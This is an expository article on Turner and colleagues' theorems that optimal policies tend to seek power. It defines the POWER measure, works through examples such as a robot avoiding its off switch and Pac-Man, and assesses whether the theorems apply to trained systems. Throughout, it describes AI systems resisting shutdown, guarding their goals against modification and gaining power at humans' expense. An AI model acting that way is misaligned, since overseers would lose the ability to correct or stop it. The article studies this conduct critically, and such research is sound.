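# Theorems that optimal policies seek power, and whether they apply to trained AI systems

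## Background: the claim that capable agents will seek power, and the argument built on the theorems

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In AI safety, it is the usual reason for expecting that a capable AI system would seek power even if nobody designed it to. Between 2019 and 2022, Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and several co-authors formalized the claim. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in many formal environments, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals, in a precise sense of "most". *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved a version for agents that do not choose optimally.

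Writers on AI risk cite these results to support the forecast that advanced AI will seek power. In *Artificial Intelligence*, their survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) list both papers as attempts to prove formally that various behaviors are instrumentally convergent. Turner later came to think that part of this reasoning misleads people about trained systems. Most of the dispute concerns the several further steps needed to get from a theorem about ideal agents to a forecast about trained ones.

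### The informal claim

The claim goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in conference proceedings in February 2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, acquire resources, and protect themselves from harm and their goals from modification. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

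The standard illustration is a chess-playing robot, which Omohundro (2009) used in *AGI-08 Talk*, a short talk on the paper. A robot that is switched off plays no chess. If it selects whatever action best serves its goal of playing good chess, it will rank any action that leaves it switched off very low and will act to prevent that outcome, even if nobody has given it a fear of death. By the same reasoning, it will favor getting more resources, since these help it play better, and disfavor any change to its goal, since a robot with a different goal would play less chess.

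Omohundro also gave a reason to expect AI systems to calculate in this way. Suppose an agent would rather be in Memphis than in New York, in New York than in Chicago, and in Chicago than in Memphis. It could travel in circles indefinitely, using up time and energy without becoming any better off by its own standards. According to a theorem of economics, an agent that avoids every loss of this kind behaves as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a numerical score to each outcome. Omohundro expected that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such weaknesses and so come closer to maximizing expected utility.

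Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, conceded that the argument fails for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but held that it works for almost any simple goal. "Almost any" is a claim about how many goals there are of each kind. Omohundro did not count them, and Turner's theorems are an attempt to do so.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This conclusion depends on the agents recognizing what would help them, which Bostrom thought was more likely the more intelligent they were. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

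Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we cannot infer a system's goals from its capability, but instrumental convergence still offers a way to predict some of its behavior. The prediction is loose, and Bostrom listed cases where it fails. For example, an agent might change its own goals to win the trust of partners who can inspect them.

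### The charge of anthropomorphism

Critics have long replied that this projects human drives onto machines. LeCun (2019), then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made this case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay for a Scientific American blog. They argue that people conflate intelligence with the urge to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain dominance and reproduce. But intelligence is only a means of pursuing goals and doesn't supply them. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favored it. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador conclude that the intelligence of these systems can serve whatever goals people set. They also cite intelligent animals that show little drive to dominate, such as orangutans, which live largely alone, and female Asian elephants, which cooperate closely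 without clear dominance hierarchies.

This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence itself brings a will to dominate, but Omohundro and Bostrom were making a different claim. The chess robot has no survival instinct. It resists being switched off because it has a goal and is skilled at planning. Bostrom shared some of the critics' unease and avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like those people feel. He pointed out that people do not normally have a drive to fill out a tax return, yet they file one because failing to do so would get in the way of much else that they want.

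The objection is stronger against the background assumption that the machine has a goal and plans how to achieve it. Bales and colleagues say this assumption may deserve more scrutiny. They report Joseph Carlsmith's argument that developers will build goal-directed systems because they are so useful for complex tasks, or that training will produce them unintentionally. They contrast this with Eric Drexler's view that advanced AI without such goals is both possible and desirable. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) traces the fear of AI to the idea of a machine that wants something, and then asks whether a machine can want anything.

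### From words to a model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modeled an agent that acts in several regions of a universe to maximize a total score. They proved that if extracting resources from one region yields at least as much as it uses up, and those resources permit a better result elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from that region, even if the agent is indifferent to the region itself. To prove this, they had to add resources to the model separately, as things that make more actions available and are never harmful to have. In their toy example, the universe consists of bits, and burning a bit yields energy for changing others. For almost any starting arrangement, an agent that cares only about the bits in other regions burns all, or all but one, of the bits in the region it does not care about.

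Turner and co-authors did not use the separate ingredient. Their theorems start with only a map of which situations can lead to which others, and describe what an agent would do on that map under many different goals.

The terms for describing such maps come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on what it does. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the decision problem is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

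Suppose a robot can be in one of five states: Junction, Off, Hall, Library or Garden. At Junction, it can switch itself off or walk to Hall. From Hall, it can walk to Library or Garden. Once it enters Off, Library or Garden, it stays there for good. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. For example, one policy is to walk to Hall from Junction and to Library from Hall.

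A reward function assigns a number to each state. Let each time step in Off be worth 0.5, each step in the library 0.8, each step in the garden 0.2, and the other states nothing. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later reward counts: a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ^*t* times its face value. (Economists often use the term the other way round. Here a rate close to 1 means a patient agent.) The robot's two serious options then have these totals:

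- Off: 0.5 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.5γ / (1 − γ)
- Library: 0.8 × (γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.8γ² / (1 − γ)

The library gives more reward per step than Off but takes one step longer to reach, so its total discounted reward is higher only when γ is above 0.625. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 6.48 for the library and 4.5 for Off. At γ = 0.5, they are 0.4 for the library and 0.5 for Off. An optimal policy collects at least as much discounted reward as any other policy, so with this reward function the optimal choice for a patient robot (one with a high γ) is to walk to the library, and for an impatient one it is to switch itself off.

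With γ still at 0.9, there are six ways to assign the three numbers to Off, Library and Garden. Pressing the switch is optimal in the two cases where Off gets the 0.8, and taking the hall is optimal in the other four. This happens because the switch leads to one resting place and the hall leads to two, not because the robot has any instinct. The theorems generalize this kind of count.

A trained policy is the policy a learning algorithm produces, and it need not be optimal. For example, if each practice run starts at the junction and the robot happens to press the switch in the early runs, collecting 0.5 a step, the algorithm may settle on pressing the switch and the robot may never find the library.

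### How reinforcement learning trains a network

In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a very large formula that turns a description of the situation into a probability for each action. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters. With random parameters, the network acts more or less at random. The training program runs the network for a while and records its actions and the rewards that followed. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would make the better-rewarded actions more likely and the worse-rewarded ones less likely, makes those changes, and starts again. Researchers call these techniques policy-gradient methods. Developers of language models apply similar training to a network that has already learned to predict text. The training program usually uses the reward to calculate the parameter changes, and the network need never receive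 it as an input.

The designer chooses the reward but, as Bales and colleagues explain, does not specify how the system carries out its task. A reward that looks reasonable can lead to behavior the designer did not intend. In one boat-racing video game, the designers rewarded in-game points, and the trained system steered the boat in circles to keep collecting points instead of winning the race.

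### The argument in five premises

Drawing a forecast about AI systems from the theorems requires an argument like the one below. It is a reconstruction of how people have used the theorems, and any one author may not accept every step.

1. Power in the theorems' sense, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state on average over many goals, is the kind of power people worry about.
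2. In environments like ours, seeking that power is optimal for most reward functions.
3. The goals that real AI systems get are like most goals.
4. Trained systems choose in a way the theorems cover.
5. The training reward is the goal the trained system pursues.

If all five hold, trained AI systems will tend to seek power of the worrying kind.

The theorems bear most directly on premise 2, but they don't establish it on their own. The robot avoids its off switch under four of the six shuffles because of where the resting places lie. If three more of them lay behind the switch, most shuffles would favor the switch instead. Anyone who applies the theorems to the real world therefore has to argue that shutdown is a dead end there and that a system that keeps running has many different futures open to it. Premise 1 raises a question about what "power" means. People who fear an AI takeover mean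 control that comes at the expense of humans, whereas the formal measure concerns what one agent could obtain, even in an environment with no humans.

The argument needs premise 3 because what holds for most possible goals may not hold for the goals AI systems actually have. For example, most strings of letters are not English sentences, but we can infer very little from that about what an author will write. Bales and colleagues, drawing on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, make the similar point that human intentions, technical limits and training procedures will all constrain the goals of future systems, so those goals may or may not be typical of goals in general.

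Premise 4 introduces the gap between optimal and trained policies. A theorem about the best possible policy does not apply to a robot that never found the library. Bostrom's "therefore" had the same gap, since an aim can be useful to an agent that never discovers its use. Turner and Tadepalli wrote their 2022 paper partly for this reason, noting that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

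Premise 5 is the easiest to overlook, because "reward function" means what the agent is trying to get in the theorems, but the source of the signal that changes the network in training. A robot that earned its reward in the library might have learned to head for books, or just to turn left after the hall, since either habit would have earned the same reward. One can try to avoid premise 5 by applying the theorems directly to whatever goal the system has learned, but premise 3 then becomes a claim about learned goals, which no designer writes down and which are much harder to inspect than a reward function.

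The main dates in the dispute are these:

- 2019: Turner releases the first preprint on optimal policies and power.
- 2021: NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, publishes the paper by Turner and colleagues.
- 2022: NeurIPS publishes the extension by Turner and Tadepalli.
- 2022: Turner publishes an essay disputing that reward is what a trained system aims at.
- January 2023: a revised preprint of the 2021 paper appears.

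## Power defined as the average value an agent could obtain

On the dispositional view, power is the ability to bring things about, whether or not one ever does. Turner and colleagues adopt this view and define power as the ability to achieve goals in general. Money gives an agent power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and physical restraint takes power away. According to Premise 1, this is the kind of power people worry about in AI systems, so it matters exactly what the formal measure, written POWER, counts.

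### Building the formula

For a single reward function R, the optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent can collect starting from state s, at discount rate γ. To measure how useful the state is in general, Turner and colleagues average the optimal value over many reward functions drawn at random. They also interpret this average by imagining an agent that receives one random task after another, with enough time in between to go anywhere it likes. The best place for it to wait is the state where the average is highest.

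The full definition adds a subtraction and a rescaling:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions. The subtraction removes the reward of the present state, which the agent gets whatever it does next. Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ converts the total into a reward per step. As in the robot's totals, a reward of r on every step after the present one adds up to γr / (1 − γ), which the rescaling turns back into r. POWER is therefore roughly the reward per step in the best future open to the agent, averaged over reward functions. Without the rescaling, the totals would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

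Suppose an agent can eat candy, eat a chocolate bar or hug a friend, and then stays in the state it picks forever. Each of the three states gets its own random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent picks the state with the highest reward, so its POWER is the average of the largest of three random numbers. If we place *n* random points between 0 and 1, they leave *n* + 1 gaps that are equally long on average, so the largest point lies on average at *n* / (*n* + 1). Three options therefore give a POWER of 3/4, two give 2/3, and a single option gives 1/2.

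The minimum POWER is above zero because even an agent with no control over its future gets, on average across random goals, half the maximum reward. Turner and colleagues write that a deactivated agent has no power, but under their measure it has this minimum, which equals the average reward of a single state. The robot from the previous section has a POWER of 1/2 in Off and 2/3 in Hall, where it can still choose between the library and the garden.

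The measure also reflects whether an agent can keep what it chooses. Turner and colleagues compare three states, again with uniform rewards. The first offers no choice and has a POWER of 1/2. The second lets the agent choose between two states and stay in the better one, for a POWER of 2/3. The third also offers a choice between two states, but the agent must return to the start on the following step before choosing again. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), a weighted average of the other two values. At γ = 0.9 this is about 0.59. For a very impatient agent it approaches 2/3, because that agent cares only about the next step, when it has a choice.

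### Power-seeking as a comparison between actions

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a next state with more POWER. At Junction, walking to Hall seeks POWER compared with pressing the off switch, because POWER is 2/3 at Hall and 1/2 in the off state. The definition compares actions and does not sort agents into power-seekers and others. Once the robot walks on from Hall to the library, its POWER falls to 1/2, much as a consumer earns money and then spends it. An agent that cared only about POWER might never give it up. Turner and colleagues prove that, in the limit of complete patience, staying put preserves at least as much POWER as any other action, where the map allows it.

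Whether one action counts as power-seeking compared with another can depend on the discount rate γ, which reflects how much the agent cares about the future. Suppose one path leads straight to a choice between two resting places, and another leads through a waiting room to a choice among three. At the start of the first path, the agent has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate. At the start of the second, it has (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4, because it has no choice on the first step and three options afterwards. The two are equal at γ = 2/3. The second path has more POWER at γ = 0.9 (0.725 against 0.667) but less at γ = 0.5 (0.625 against 0.667).

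POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. Suppose the rewards for Off always fall between 0.9 and 1, while those for the library and garden are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Off then has a POWER of 0.95 and Hall only 1/3, so the robot seeks POWER by switching itself off, even though Hall offers more choices. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently tailored distribution can make almost any action useful for most goals, so their early proofs assumed that every state's reward came independently from the same distribution.

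This matters for premise 1, because we can't calculate an agent's POWER from a map of its options alone. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion in a more abstract framework. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may have little predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. He expects the claim to be more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

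### Empowerment, and options the agent cannot find

An older measure requires no assumptions about goals. Christoph Salge and colleagues define an agent's empowerment as the maximum amount of information that its actions can carry about what it will observe *n* steps later. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent could bring about at that step. In the candy, chocolate and hug example, the agent's empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

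Turner and colleagues object that the choice of *n* is arbitrary. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether *n* is even or odd, so it never settles on a long-run value. They also describe two maps with the same empowerment at every *n* but different amounts of control. In both, the agent passes through an intermediate state to reach a final one. In the first map, the choice of intermediate state restricts the choice of final state, while in the second the agent can choose each separately. Only the second map guarantees that the agent can reach both the intermediate state and the final state it wants. POWER distinguishes the maps because it adds up rewards along the whole path. Turner and colleagues accept that one could repair empowerment to handle such cases, and prefer POWER mainly because it fits more naturally with Markov decision processes.

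A weakness of POWER is that it assumes the agent plays perfectly. Some series of actions would get you the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues construct an extreme case with two rooms, each offering an astronomically large number of actions. In the left-hand room, half the actions lead to one resting place and half lead to another. In the right-hand room, one action leads to a third resting place, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With uniformly distributed rewards and a patient agent, the right-hand room has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two special ones, so in practice the right-hand room gives it no choice of resting place.

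They fix this by replacing the best possible policy in the formula with the policy the agent would actually find for each goal. The left-hand room then scores 2/3 and the right-hand room 1/2. This version is closer to what we ordinarily mean by power, and it lets an agent gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better position. But to use it, we have to know what the agent can work out, which the map doesn't show.

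### Seeking POWER is not always optimal

The definition does not guarantee that optimal agents seek POWER. If it did, the claim that they tend to do so would be true by definition. Turner and colleagues give a simple case in which acting optimally does not always mean seeking POWER. A traveler at a fork can walk to a lodge or to a town square. The traveler could settle for good at the lodge or in either of two houses beyond the square. A path also leads from the lodge to the square.

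The traveler can still reach three final homes from the lodge, but only two from the square. For a very patient traveler with uniform rewards, the lodge has a POWER of 3/4 and the square 2/3. Yet going to the lodge is optimal for only a third of goals, those in which the lodge has the highest reward. In the other two thirds, one of the houses has the highest reward, so stopping at the lodge is a useless detour.

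Turner gave a more vivid version in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, in which you can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. You could spend an extra moment upgrading the teleporter to reach that spot too. The upgrade would increase your power, but for almost every destination you would do better to leave at once.

An early version of the paper contains another counterexample, this one without a detour. An agent at a crossroads can enter a glade and stay there forever, or walk to an oasis, then to a rock, and from there to one of two final places. Rewards are independent and skewed toward high values, with probability *x*² of falling below *x*. At γ = 0.12, the oasis has slightly more POWER than the glade (about 0.68 against 0.67) because its path later offers a choice. Turner and colleagues report that entering the glade is nevertheless optimal for about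 91 percent of reward functions.

The stated direction is right but the size is wrong. After rescaling, the glade is the better choice whenever its reward exceeds 0.88 times the oasis's reward plus 0.106 times the rock's plus 0.014 times the better of the two final rewards, which has a probability of about 51 percent. An agent this impatient is mostly comparing the glade with the oasis, and either is equally likely to have the higher reward. The glade has a slight edge because a single draw from this lopsided distribution tends to exceed a weighted average of several. This small majority shows that the option with more POWER need not be optimal for most goals, but the example gives no reason to think that an option's POWER and the share of goals for which it is optimal often differ widely.

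These cases show that the definition alone does not imply that optimal agents usually seek POWER. Proving that requires identifying the kinds of map on which choices that leave more options are also optimal for more goals.

### Having options and having power over people

Other people affect an agent's POWER only as part of the environment, by influencing which states follow which. If the robot gains access to a second garden that nobody else wanted, its POWER may rise just as much as if it locked its owner out of the first. But the usual argument for AI catastrophe, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets it out, depends on the claim that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.

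POWER is also useful for benevolent goals. An agent that wants to produce a vaccine can do more from a position with many options. On AXRP, Turner agreed that power-seeking is not bad in itself and that an agent could seek power responsibly. He still thought that most of the ways an agent could come to seek power would end badly, because few would lead it to use that power for people's benefit. His conclusion depends on a judgment about which goals AI systems are likely to have, which doesn't follow from the POWER measure.

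Premise 1 therefore holds only in part. An AI system that took control of the world from humans would have a great deal of POWER, but an agent can also gain POWER without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues wrote that they believed very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they left to future work when seeking POWER disempowers others.

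Jacob Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, did some of that work in 2021 by extending POWER to games with several players. A player's POWER is the best result they could get, averaged over their possible goals, given how everyone else actually plays. Stavrianos proved that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their combined POWER is at least that total. It equals the total only at a Nash equilibrium, where each player is already responding as well as possible to the others.

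When two beginners play chess, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0, only one point is available. But each makes enough mistakes that the other could win by playing perfectly, so their combined POWER is 2. As they improve, each makes fewer mistakes for the other to exploit, and the sum falls toward 1. Stavrianos took this as a sign that power grows scarcer as agents become more capable. The theorem supports that conclusion only where the agents' interests are completely opposed, and people who fear an AI takeover disagree with people who expect cooperation about whether AI and human interests would be so opposed.

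Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed Turner on this point with the example of someone who invents the computer and sells copies, making both themselves and their customers more capable. Turner replied that he had no formal account of games that are not zero-sum. Informally, he thought that people already compete hard for power, so most easy ways for an AI system to gain more would involve taking it from someone. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reported that POWER did not seem to be scarce in the relevant sense when all players receive the same reward. It hypothesized that scarcity depends more generally on how well the players' goals align.

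Edouard Harris simulated cases in between by placing two agents, representing a human and an AI, on a grid. Even when their goals were unrelated and they could not block each other, positions that gave one agent high POWER tended to give the other low POWER. On a more complicated grid, forbidding the agents to occupy the same cell made the conflict stronger. This is evidence that agents can come into conflict without having opposed goals, though the setup favors that result because the human agent learns its behavior before the AI arrives and never adapts to the AI.

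An AI system can also reduce one person's options by helping another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyzes an assistant that learns to increase its user's empowerment, in Salge's sense, while a bystander shares the environment. Some of the assistant's actions help the user but harm the bystander, and others may incidentally benefit the bystander. Whether the bystander has less control than under a different assistant depends on which effect is larger.

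## What the theorems prove, and in which environments

Premise 2 is that in environments like ours, seeking POWER is optimal for most reward functions. To prove a claim of this form, Turner and colleagues needed a way to compare the options on different parts of a map, and a definition of "most" that did not depend on guessing how likely each goal is.

### What counts as an option

A policy's total reward depends only on how it divides its time among the states. Turner and colleagues describe this division with a visit distribution, a list with one number for each state. A visit *t* steps from now adds γ^*t* to that state's number. For a policy π that starts in state s:

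f(π, s, γ) = Σ γ^*t* × (the probability of being in each state after *t* steps), summed over *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

The robot at Junction has three policies worth telling apart. At γ = 0.9, their visit distributions are:

| Policy | Junction | Hall | Off | Library | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the library | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Go to the garden | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

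Every row adds up to 10, which is 1 / (1 − γ), because total discounted time is the same for every policy. To find a policy's value, we multiply each entry in its row by that state's reward and add the results. If the reward is 0.8 per step in the library and 0 in the hall, the middle row gives 8.1 × 0.8 = 6.48, the same total as before.

In the theorems, the agent's options at a state s are the set of rows available from s, written F(s). Extra doors from the hall into the same library would add no rows to this set. Some rows are never strictly the best under any reward function. Suppose the hall had a chute that dropped the robot into the library or the garden with equal probability. Its row would lie halfway between the other two, so it could never be strictly better than both. Turner and colleagues call a row non-dominated if it is strictly the best for some reward function.

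### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward function contains every reward function we can make from it by shuffling which state gets which reward. Here are the six ways to shuffle the robot's rewards among its three resting places, with the optimal choice at γ = 0.9:

| Off | Library | Garden | Optimal choice at Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Switch off |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Switch off |
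| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Hall, then library |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Hall, then library |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Hall, then garden |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Hall, then garden |

Four of the six favor the hall. The full orbit also includes shuffles that give Junction or Hall one of the three rewards and move a zero to a resting place. It contains 60 reward functions, of which 40 favor the hall and 20 favor the switch.

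The formal definition of "most" compares two quantities, f₁ and f₂, that depend on the reward function. For example, f₁ might be 1 when walking to the hall is optimal and 0 when it is not, with f₂ defined in the same way for the switch. Then f₁ ≥ f₂ for most reward functions if, in every orbit,

(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂).

This is stricter than the everyday word "most" because the inequality has to hold within every orbit, not just across all goals taken together. It is also looser, since an even split is enough and ties count for neither side. It guarantees only that the favored option does at least as well as its rival for at least half the members of each orbit.

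The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions, which we need to discuss POWER. For a distribution, we shuffle which state has which range of possible rewards. Suppose that Off's reward lies between 0.9 and 1, as in the previous section's tailored distribution, and every other state's reward lies between 0 and 0.5. The orbit then has five members, one for each state that could have the high range. Off has more POWER than Hall in the tailored distribution, but Hall has more in the other four.

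### The matching argument

The proofs depend on pairing reward functions. In any row of the table where switching off is optimal, swapping the rewards of Off and Library gives the library the 0.8, so the robot should take the hall. The swap turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth.

The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because swapping again would restore both originals. Each reward function that favors the switch therefore has its own partner in the same orbit that favors the hall, so at least as many favor the hall as favor the switch, whatever the rewards are.

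The argument does not work in reverse, because swapping Off and Library does not turn every reward function that favors the hall into one that favors the switch. If the garden has the highest reward, the hall is optimal both before and after the swap.

A second swap, of Off with Garden, produces the last two rows of the table, which is why the hall wins by two to one here. The 2021 theorems use one swap at a time, so they guarantee only "at least half". Turner and colleagues conjectured that the majority grows with the number of options. Turner's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes later proofs of lower bounds that grow with the number of options.

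### Keeping options open

To apply the matching argument to a whole map, Turner and colleagues look for a copy of a smaller set of options inside a larger one. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if a single swap of states, which may exchange several pairs at once, turns every distribution in the second set into one in the first. Turner and colleagues call such swaps environmental symmetries, and their results apply only where a suitable one exists.

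Proposition 6.6 concerns POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated rows of F(s′), then for every discount rate γ from 0 to 1,

POWER(s, γ) ≥ POWER(s′, γ) for most reward distributions.

Suppose an environment has two lobbies, one with doors to two rooms and the other with doors to three, and the agent must stay in whichever room it enters. If we swap the lobbies, and swap the two-door lobby's rooms with two of the three-door lobby's rooms, the two-door lobby's options match some of the three-door lobby's. The three-door lobby therefore has at least as much POWER as the two-door lobby for most distributions.

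Proposition 6.9 concerns actions. Write F(s, a) for the visit distributions of policies that take action a in state s, and P(s, a, γ) for the probability that a is optimal there. If F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, a′), then for every γ,

P(s, a, γ) ≥ P(s, a′, γ) for most reward distributions.

This result requires that the agent can't use a third action at s to reach any of the states it can reach by taking a or a′. The proposition also implies that a usually leads to at least as much POWER as a′ if the agent can't return to s after taking a′.

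The copy has to be exact, and for the robot at Junction it isn't. The row for switching off contains a 9, and reordering the 0.9 and 8.1 in the library's row can't produce a 9. The rows differ because Off is one step away and the library is two. If we move the switch into a separate room, reaching Off also takes two steps. Swapping the switch room with Hall, and Off with Library, then makes the rows match, so Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount rate, even for a very impatient robot.

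Turner applied the same reasoning to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Once the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact. He argued that for each reward function that favors breaking the vase, a swap could produce one that favors leaving it alone, and that optimal policies would therefore tend to leave it alone.

### Shutdown and very patient agents

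For shutdown, Turner and colleagues used a result about agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average depends only on the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state, so how long it takes to get there doesn't matter. A list of these shares is called a recurrent state distribution, and RSD(s) is the set of such lists available from state s. The robot has three: all its time in Off, all in Library, or all in Garden.

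Let D and D′ be two groups of these long-run outcomes. Theorem 6.13 applies if D contains a copy of D′ and if none of the outcomes in either group shares a state with the non-dominated outcomes outside both groups. Then

P(D, average) ≥ P(D′, average) for most reward distributions,

where P is now the probability that some outcome in the group maximizes average reward. Put simply, very patient agents tend to end up in the larger group.

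This theorem also gives the correct result for the previous section's traveler, because it depends on the number of final homes, two of which lie beyond the square, and not on the lodge's higher POWER.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single resting place x. If the agent can reach at least one other resting place, then

P(any long-run outcome except x, average) ≥ P(x, average) for most reward distributions.

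Shutdown is one such x. An agent that is off stays off, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. The corollary implies less about states where the agent can stay but can also leave. For example, a robot that can stand still in the middle of a room will tend not to stand there forever, but it may well pass through.

With only one alternative to shutdown, the corollary allows an even split between reward functions that favor shutdown and those that favor avoiding it. An early version of the paper gives an example in which more of them favor avoiding it, using a small grid from a standard AI textbook. The agent can stay forever in any of eleven states, one of which represents shutdown. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. A sufficiently patient agent therefore avoids shutdown for 10/11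 of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues add that this fraction stays the same if the agent must act to prevent shutdown, however complicated the necessary steps are. This is because the agent is extremely patient, so any finite effort is negligible compared with an unlimited future. The result therefore does not show how much effort an agent with an ordinary discount rate would make to avoid shutdown.

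### Pac-Man

In Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze while ghosts chase it. Turner and colleagues keep the game's rules of movement but discard its score, and ask which moves are optimal as the reward function varies. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final position and never changes again.

Suppose a ghost is immediately to the player's left. Moving left leads to one particular game-over screen, while moving right lets play continue toward many other possible endings. If a reward function makes that game-over screen the best place to stay forever, swapping the screen's reward with that of a screen reachable only by moving right produces a reward function that favors moving right. By Corollary 6.14, a player that maximizes average reward will tend not to die at once.

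Many of the other endings are also game-over screens, with Pac-Man and the ghosts in different positions. A reward function may favor moving right only because it gives a high reward to a death later in the game. Optimal players therefore tend to keep future endings available, and to survive only as long as survival does that. Turner expected them to tend to complete levels, since most of the remaining possibilities are in later levels, and to eat ghosts only when that helped.

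The result also depends on how much the player values future rewards. A player that cares only about the next step compares the game-over screen with the next position on the board, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed, each is equally likely to be better.

The early version of the paper acknowledges that optimal Pac-Man players do not seek power in the real world, because the model contains only the game. Turner and colleagues took the results to suggest that optimal policies would seek real-world power when the environment models the real world. To apply the theorems there, we have to assume that this model has the symmetries they require.

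### From random rewards to shuffled ones

Earlier forms of these theorems, in the sixth version of the preprint (2020), assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. This assumption ruled out tailored distributions like the one that favored Off.

The assumption that each state's reward is drawn independently does not describe real goals well. If a robot's goal is to keep a kitchen clean, two states that differ only in the position of a spoon should have nearly the same reward. Under independent draws, their rewards are as unrelated as those of any other two states. Turner and colleagues suspected, but had not proved, that optimal policies would still tend to seek power under more plausible goals. Their examples were cleaning a room, making coffee and creating a vaccine, none of which a deactivated agent can do.

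The orbit version drops the assumption that every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. It allows any distribution over reward functions, including one that puts all its weight on a single reward function, and says that the inequality holds for most of the distributions in its orbit, which are the versions produced by shuffling the states. The older setting is a special case in which shuffling changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member and "most" means that the inequality holds for that distribution.

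The 2020 version gave a probability for a goal drawn in a specified way. The published version is more general, but it gives only a count of goals within an orbit, which does not tell us whether a particular goal belongs to the majority. Premise 3 concerns whether such counts can predict anything about real systems.

### The assumptions, and what fails without them

The map must have finitely many states and actions. With infinitely many states, an orbit can contain infinitely many reward functions on each side, and comparing their numbers no longer has a clear meaning. Non-dominated options also become difficult to define. Turner has defended the restriction by arguing that a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes.

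The agent must also be able to observe the full state. Suppose that someone swaps the signs on the hall's two doors at random and the robot can't tell which door leads to the library. The hall still leads to two resting places, but the robot can get only an even gamble between them. If we judge by average reward, two of the six shuffles now favor the switch, two favor the hall and two are ties, so the hall no longer has a majority. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that most real tasks are only partly observable, and they regarded their results as suggestive for such tasks.

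Every result concerns optimal policies, so none of them covers a policy that falls short of optimal, like that of the robot that never found the library. Turner noted that he could extend the results to nearly optimal policies, but that the permitted shortfall might be extremely small. Turner and Tadepalli address other kinds of decision-making.

The symmetry has to be exact. If the library door has a one percent chance of jamming and leaving the robot in the hall for another step, the library's visit distribution no longer matches that of an Off state two steps away. If the garden door can also jam in the same way, Proposition 6.9 no longer applies at ordinary discount rates. The tendency probably changes very little, because these theorems give sufficient conditions, not necessary ones.

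Without a suitable symmetry, however, the environment's structure alone may not determine which option is more likely to be optimal. In one small example by Turner and colleagues, two routes are equally likely to be optimal when rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, but one route's probability rises to as much as about 54 percent when the distribution is skewed toward high values.

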